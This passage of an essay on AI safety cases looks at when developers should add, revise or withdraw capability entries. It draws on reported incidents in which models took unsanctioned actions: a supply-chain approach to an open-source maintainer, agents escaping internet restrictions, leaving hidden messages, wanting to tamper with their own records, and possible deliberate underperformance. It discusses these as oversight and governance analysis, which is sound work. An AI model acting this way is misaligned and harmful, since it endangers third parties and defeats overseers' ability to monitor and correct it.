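AISI had an incident of its own in the same month. It had given agents internet access during a cyber test so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows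 of no harm.

Another 59 runs under the same conditions would probably have produced about five more with such actions, so estimating the rate precisely would have meant harming strangers.

In September, AISI saw Astra carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations that put no third parties at risk. AISI used a pre-release version with the classifiers that block cyberattacks switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports these attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

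OpenAI's own simulation, which used more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

Both results could be right. Most programming jobs give a model little reason to attack a stranger, so it may behave better than its predecessor on those and worse when an attack would help. A safety case for an office programming assistant could reasonably cite OpenAI's simulation if it also mentioned AISI's. A safety case for letting Astra run cyber tests with its classifiers off should start from the 29.2%.

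A simulation leaves out several things that mattered in July, including a real victim. Simulated maintainers may be easier or harder to deceive than real ones, so a successful attack on them is better evidence of what the model will try than of what it can achieve. The model may also realise that nobody is real and behave worse than it otherwise would. That possibility shouldn't reassure anyone much, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is still dangerous to them. Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper on the July incident, which says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

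Simulations also contain only what their builders thought to include. The Hugging Face break-in depended on flaws that nobody knew about and on a message board that no human had designed. A mock-up built that spring from simplified parts would probably have lacked both, and testers would have had to run thousands of agents in it for days to see what they did together.

### Outside investigators

When only the developer has access, the obvious remedy is to give an outsider access too. *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, complains that OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, assembled the data, supplied the computing and held the right to redact. It also complains that readers got nothing they could replay.

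The complaint is largely accurate, and Wijk and colleagues disclose most of these limits themselves. They also write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Their random check of 100 messages gives some protection against missing transcripts, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They received a broader set on the third visit, and they revised their report substantially as they went. The investigation would have been much less reliable if it had ended after two days, as planned.

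According to The Decoder, METR would like future investigations to examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has published some of its own findings on training, including a sharp rise in serious unauthorised communication between agents in one run that contributed to the research model. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this.

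Lack of access can prevent replication even without an accident. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

An outside reviewer can't repeat the work Anthropic did in August, but could check Claude's ratings of it. The reviewer would first need the complete list of work and the rule for weighting it, since a small fix and a new training method shouldn't count equally. People who hadn't seen Claude's ratings could then rate 300 items chosen at random. If they also arrived at 26%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The list would be full of trade secrets, so the reviewers would probably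 have to work at Anthropic's offices.

Reviewers would mainly check whether the rating model credits Claude with leading too much of the work. Suppose the model recognises 80% of the work that Claude leads, but also credits Claude with 20% of the rest. If Claude's true share were 10%, the model would report 26%. The February figure is some protection against this, because a model with those error rates would have reported at least 20% then too, but only if Anthropic used the same rating model and definitions both times. A reviewer could check this by having the August model re-rate February's work.

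How much of this checking a safety case needs depends on the claim. Anthropic's own figure is enough to record that Claude can do a substantial part of AI research under supervision, because Anthropic is admitting to an adverse capability. But somebody else should check the ratings before Anthropic uses them to argue that Claude leads *no more* than a quarter of the work and that the risk is therefore still manageable.

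### The comparison with air accidents

Aviation regulators have long changed rules after accidents that nobody would deliberately repeat. In 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off the coast of New York, killing all 230 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded. The board thought a short circuit had most likely ignited the vapour but never established this for certain. The Federal Aviation Administration still issued a rule in 2008 to make airliners' fuel tanks less flammable.

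The investigators repeated parts of the accident. They measured temperatures inside the tanks of another 747 in flight and set off explosions in a scale model. They had shown that the vapour could ignite and that the explosion could destroy the aircraft, so they didn't need to know how often such explosions happen. Resampling a decision or testing a new monitor on old logs is also a partial repetition, and it can justify a new safeguard in the same way.

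The comparison is weaker for the investigation itself. The Safety Board has legal powers to obtain evidence, and manufacturers help it establish the facts but can't redact its report, whereas METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's invitation. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied had also expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, a problem that crash investigators don't face with an aircraft's flight recorder.

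Another difference is how long the lesson stays useful. Airliners of one design fly for decades, so a fault in one can warn of the same fault in the others. OpenAI withdrew its research model within two weeks of the break-in, and the next model will behave differently. Test environments change more slowly. On 19 July another internal model, from the same family as Astra but trained differently, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. OpenAI's findings about the isolation of its test environment therefore applied to a second model almost at once, but other models may or may not join an attack as the research model did.

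### Whether such an event should count

If a safety case could include only repeatable events, cleaning up after an accident would also rule it out as evidence. OpenAI had excellent reasons to withdraw the model and close the flaws, but both steps made the break-in harder to reproduce. Requiring repeatability is too dangerous because it would give less careful developers an incentive to take the same steps just to keep such events out of their safety cases.

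Developers should be required to preserve their models and logs, and defenders of a replication rule can offer this as a reply. But in doing so they concede the main point, that good records can substitute for replication.

The best argument against a provisional entry here is that nobody could ever disprove it. A provisional entry is supposed to include the test that would settle it, but in this case nobody may run that test. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. If that is right, a developer might spend years guarding later models against a coincidence.

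The coincidence was less rare than it sounds, because agents had been leaving one another messages and escaping onto the internet since May. The worry about permanence is more serious, but it applies mainly to a broadly worded entry such as "our models attack other companies". OpenAI could test a narrower entry on each new model by resampling the decisions saved from July and running a large group of agents on impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the test environment. Until then, OpenAI should assume in its safety case for testing that model that the agents would look for a way out and might find one.

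## Revising the safety case and withdrawing an entry

OpenAI could test every new model for the behaviour it saw in July, but only if somebody is assigned to run the tests and somebody has the power to stop work when the results contradict the safety case. In late September 2026, the company proposed rules for this in its guidelines on safety cases for frontier training.

### Who can stop a training run

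The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later decisions to use a model inside the company or release it. The guidelines still extend safety cases to an earlier stage. In Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, OpenAI's chief executive says the industry designed its earlier safety frameworks mainly for deploying finished models. He adds that OpenAI already prepares safety cases before some training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly.

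An outline of the guidelines by thezvi includes dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Written dissents are useful after a surprising result, because a developer can't easily dismiss a problem that one of its own staff predicted.

Several senior managers then review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If each of three reviewers independently had a 30% chance of overlooking a flaw, all three would overlook it only 2.7% of the time. But they work for the same company and read the same document, so the real figure would be higher. Research managers would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to get it right at the start, but it may also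 discourage them from looking for evidence that it has become wrong.

The guidelines also provide for pausing a run and rolling it back. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This is a sensible default, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff responded to an alert about ExploitGym and let the run continue. It also doesn't help when a model reveals a capability by passing a test, because that triggers no alert. To catch that, a developer has to list in the safety case the results that would invalidate it, and pause the run if one occurs.

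Staff have 30 minutes to clear an alert. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, a limit it set in August. Both limits applied to the incident of 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. Unless staff had some reason in the meantime to think the alert was false, they took far longer than the 30 minutes they had to clear it.

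thezvi would most like OpenAI to count an incident from the moment a model attempts something, even if a safeguard stops it. That would suit safety cases as well, because a model that gets through nine of ten barriers has revealed nearly as much about its capability as one that gets through all ten. Another of the guidelines has a use beyond training. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as producing data or grading. If a model that graded tests turns out to be unreliable, the developer has to reopen every entry that depends on its grades.

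Dissent works only if people feel free to express it. At about the time OpenAI published the guidelines, it fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three also warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues, which could happen whoever is right. One precaution would be to send every dissent directly to the board's safety committee as well as to the managers who want the run to go ahead.

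By November, part of this was in force. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and trains frontier models without live internet access. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. Reviews between stages are a good time to look for new capabilities, but they don't remove the need for a trigger during a stage.

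### What the law requires

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories give regulators a Model Report that explains, among other things, why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code requires the update within a reasonable time but sets no fixed number of days. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes two of the triggers, which are further training that changes a model's capabilities and a new integration that increases risk. OpenAI must also reconsider the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

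California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, rely more on publication and incident reports. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* lists the main elements of such laws as public safety frameworks, model reports, reports on the risks of internal use, and incident reports. The deadlines apply mostly to incidents.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
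| OpenAI's monitoring rule | A concern surfaces in monitored activity | 30 minutes to issue an alert, then 30 to show it is false or pause |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to doubt that the risks are acceptable | A reasonable time, with a regular check every six months for the most capable models |
| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
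| RAISE Act | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |

A surprising test score would not normally count as an incident under either state law. If a model solves a hard hacking exercise in the laboratory, California's 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply, although the developer may have to mention the result in its next report on internal use or when it releases the model. The Code comes closest to a rule for new capabilities because its trigger is the failure of an argument, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

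None of the three makes replication a condition for acting. The Code calls for reproducible evaluations, but this concerns how developers run and record their tests. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than confirmation, so a developer that waited for a second laboratory before updating its Model Report could be in breach. For withdrawals, however, the Code doesn't specify how much evidence a developer needs to conclude that a previously reported capability is absent.

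### New evidence between assessments

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the Code. In it, the company commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification might fail. If those conditions are specific enough, they can serve as the list of invalidating results. "A model completes a browser attack without human help" would be a usable condition, while "capabilities increase significantly" would leave OpenAI to decide afterwards whether it had been met.

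Under OpenAI's framework, a low score on some automated tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and costly third-party evaluations, and makes an overall judgement. An unexpected high score therefore removes the grounds for ruling the capability out, and OpenAI has in the past treated the threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule the capability out. It also regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. That is the right assumption, but it makes it hard to justify lowering a rating because the model failed one round of tests.

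Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below each of its Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model could pose a severe risk. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Barrett and colleagues cite this assumption from the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card in their review of DeepMind's safety case.

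This works if the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is larger than the progress models make between tests. Suppose the alert threshold is 15 solved tasks, the critical level is 20, and models gain two tasks a month. A model just below the alert threshold could then reach the critical level in about two and a half months, so a six-month interval would be much too long. A new result between tests should override the assumption, and better tools can suddenly raise an existing model's score. *All the lab's AI safety plans* says that if a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response.

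Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, some of which METR has reviewed. In August 2026 the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That condition is plainly unmet if one of the safeguards fails. A new capability is harder to deal with, because Anthropic could follow every safeguard in the report even though a model had become able to get past them. Someone then has to ask whether the safeguards are still adequate, and scheduled reporting won't prompt that question until the next report is due.

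### Linking claims to live measurements

Researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases to reduce this delay. The developer attaches measurements to individual claims, and software flags a claim when its measurement moves outside a set limit. Lee, Zhu and colleagues build on this idea in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They argue that conventional safety cases suit systems that engineers design to a specification, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it. They therefore call for "discovery-driven" assurance, in which the developer revises the safety case as testing uncovers new capabilities.

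For example, the cyber template includes the claim that a model scores below the apprentice baseline at finding vulnerabilities. Suppose the suite has 40 challenges, the baseline is 20, the model last scored 14, and the developer has set the software to raise a warning at 17. With a new tool, the model solves one more challenge, which only experts had solved before.

A dynamic safety case with just that one measurement flags nothing, because the score rises to 15, still below the warning level, even though the model has done something no apprentice could. The developer could add a second measurement, the number of expert-level challenges solved, with a limit of zero. The software would then flag the claim and every claim that depends on it within minutes and notify the person responsible, so nobody would have to remember that the safety case contained such a claim.

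The software can't detect whether the answer had leaked, and it will raise false alarms. If a safety case has 50 measurements, each checked daily with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, staff will see one about every 20 days, which is manageable. At 1% they would see one every other day and would probably start to ignore them. A more serious limitation is that the software monitors only what somebody chose to measure. For example, the agents' message board at OpenAI would not have affected any score on a list of hacking exercises.

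Lee and colleagues would have the developer treat the same result as a discovery that could change the claims themselves. The reasoning they recommend includes abduction, which means looking for the best explanation of an observation. Here the possible explanations are a remembered answer, a faulty grader, help from the new tool, and real skill. If skill plus the tool best explains the success, the developer needs a new claim about what the model can do with such tools, and new tests to support it. Keeping the old claim with a slightly higher score would be a mistake.

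They also describe three tools for managing the revision. A "builder" adds the result to the safety case and keeps a link between each risk and its evidence. A government body or accredited third party then uses a "validator" to check that the evidence is authentic and complete and that the safeguards still work. A "registry" stores the approved versions, so that an auditor can see what the developer claimed before the discovery and what it changed afterwards. The registry would be valuable even without the other two tools, because a developer would find it hard to quietly weaken a claim when the earlier wording is on file.

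Many companies build products on a model they don't control, and its owner may update it without telling them. A hospital's safety case for a diagnostic assistant could then refer to a model that is no longer running. For such companies, any change of model version should reopen the safety case, even if no one has noticed a new capability. Large developers' policies can easily omit this trigger.

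It is too early to know how well discovery-driven assurance would work for frontier models. Lee and colleagues demonstrate it on a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where a supplier might lose a contract because of a mistake. Live measurements are quick but narrow. Discovery-driven revision can deal with unforeseen findings, but people have to interpret them, which may take days. A developer could use the measurements to trigger this interpretation and have staff add any surprises the measurements missed.

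### Grounds for withdrawing an entry

A developer should be slower to remove an entry than to add one, because omitting a real adverse capability is usually worse than listing one the model lacks. The clearest reason to withdraw an entry is that a flaw in the test explains the original success. Most tests have flaws, so the testers have to show that this one could have produced the success, then remove it and see whether the model fails. For example, if the model succeeded because an answer had leaked, it should fail on unpublished tasks of the same difficulty. If it still succeeds on those, it has the capability even though the answer leaked.

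If the developer finds no artefact, it needs enough failed reruns to justify withdrawing the entry, and the number depends on how sure it wants to be. In the worked example of the decision rule, the capability had a 34% probability of being real after the first success, and the developer should count it as long as that probability stays above 4.8%. If the developer also used 4.8% as the threshold for withdrawal, one more success could bring back an entry it had just removed. Withdrawing the entry only when the probability falls below 1% would make that less likely and leave more room for errors in the assumptions.

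| Assumption | Failures needed to fall below 4.8% | Failures needed to fall below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A model with the capability succeeds in 20% of runs | 11 | 18 |
| It succeeds in 5% of runs | 22 | 53 |
| It succeeds in 20% of runs, but there is a 30% chance that the new setup can't bring the capability out at all | No number is enough | No number is enough |

For a short task, the seven extra runs required by the stricter limit may take only an afternoon. The last row shows why the reruns need elicitation at least as strong as in the original test. If there is a 30% chance that the new setup hides the capability completely, the probability that the capability is real never falls below about 13%, even after a thousand failures. To get below 4.8%, the testers would have to be at least 90% sure that the new setup can elicit the capability. They should therefore start from the saved model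 and setup, without any newer filters, and then try better tools and prompts.

Someone independent should then review the withdrawal. The reviewer needs the logs of the original success and every rerun, including reruns the developer discarded as faulty, because it is easy to find a technical reason to leave out an unwelcome success. The reviewer should also form a view before reading the developer's conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend this order for safety case reviews in general, so that the developer's reasoning doesn't anchor the reviewer's.

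Withdrawing an entry doesn't establish that the model lacks the capability. If testers show only that the original success was an artefact, they have the same evidence about the capability as they had before that success. The developer still needs enough evidence for an inability argument before removing safeguards. When a newer model replaces the old one, the developer should carry the entry over until it has tested the new model.

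OpenAI has so far either confirmed its provisional ratings or left them provisional. It has described lifting a restriction, which is a different decision from withdrawing a rating. It had paused access to a model built for long tasks after the model pursued misaligned actions in internal use. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity.

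This is reasonable evidence that the monitoring had improved, but it would not justify withdrawing a capability from the safety case. The model was still doing the things that had worried OpenAI, and the company now relied on catching them. The severity ratings also look rather generous, since an outside reviewer might well have rated one of the missed cases above low severity. The model had found a resource missing, connected to other live machines without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

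### Developers as judges of their own evidence

Under nearly all of these rules, the developer that profits from a model also decides what the evidence about it means. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such decisions. The argument applies even more strongly to withdrawals, because withdrawing an entry usually lets the developer remove an expensive safeguard, whereas cancelling a release goes against its immediate commercial interest.

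Regulators could take over the decision, but they mostly lack the powers and staff to do so. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create an emergency power to shut systems down. thezvi points out that enforcement would rest with a single official at the Department of Commerce, and that nobody else, including the states, could act if this official weren't interested. For now, the practical alternative is outside review.

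Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case is a useful test of what outsiders can do with little access. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. The reviewers first read the safety case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then wrote their own arguments for why it might be wrong.

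They found problems that more testing of the model would not have revealed. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to write their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It also wasn't clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. And they challenged the premise that an AI system would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. Software errors have caused major damage without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code.

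Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it is a weak counterexample. CrowdStrike's failure is a good one, because it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The CrowdStrike case also shows that a safety case can need revising even when no model has done anything new. If severe harm doesn't require stealth, tests showing a lack of stealth are much less reassuring, however often testers repeat them.

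The reviewers could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed, and they had no access to unpublished evidence. They recommend that developers disclose when such evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions.

Developers have since begun to offer more access. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, except for some categories such as the design of its models. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice but complains that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September.

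Apollo's terms show how much an assessor can achieve under such an agreement. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This last term is valuable because readers will at least know where information is missing.

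Four months is too long to wait before adding an entry, and OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its cyber rating. But withdrawing an entry is not urgent, because the safeguards stay in place during the review. A developer could therefore keep the right to add entries on its own and agree not to remove one until an outside assessor has approved the evidence.
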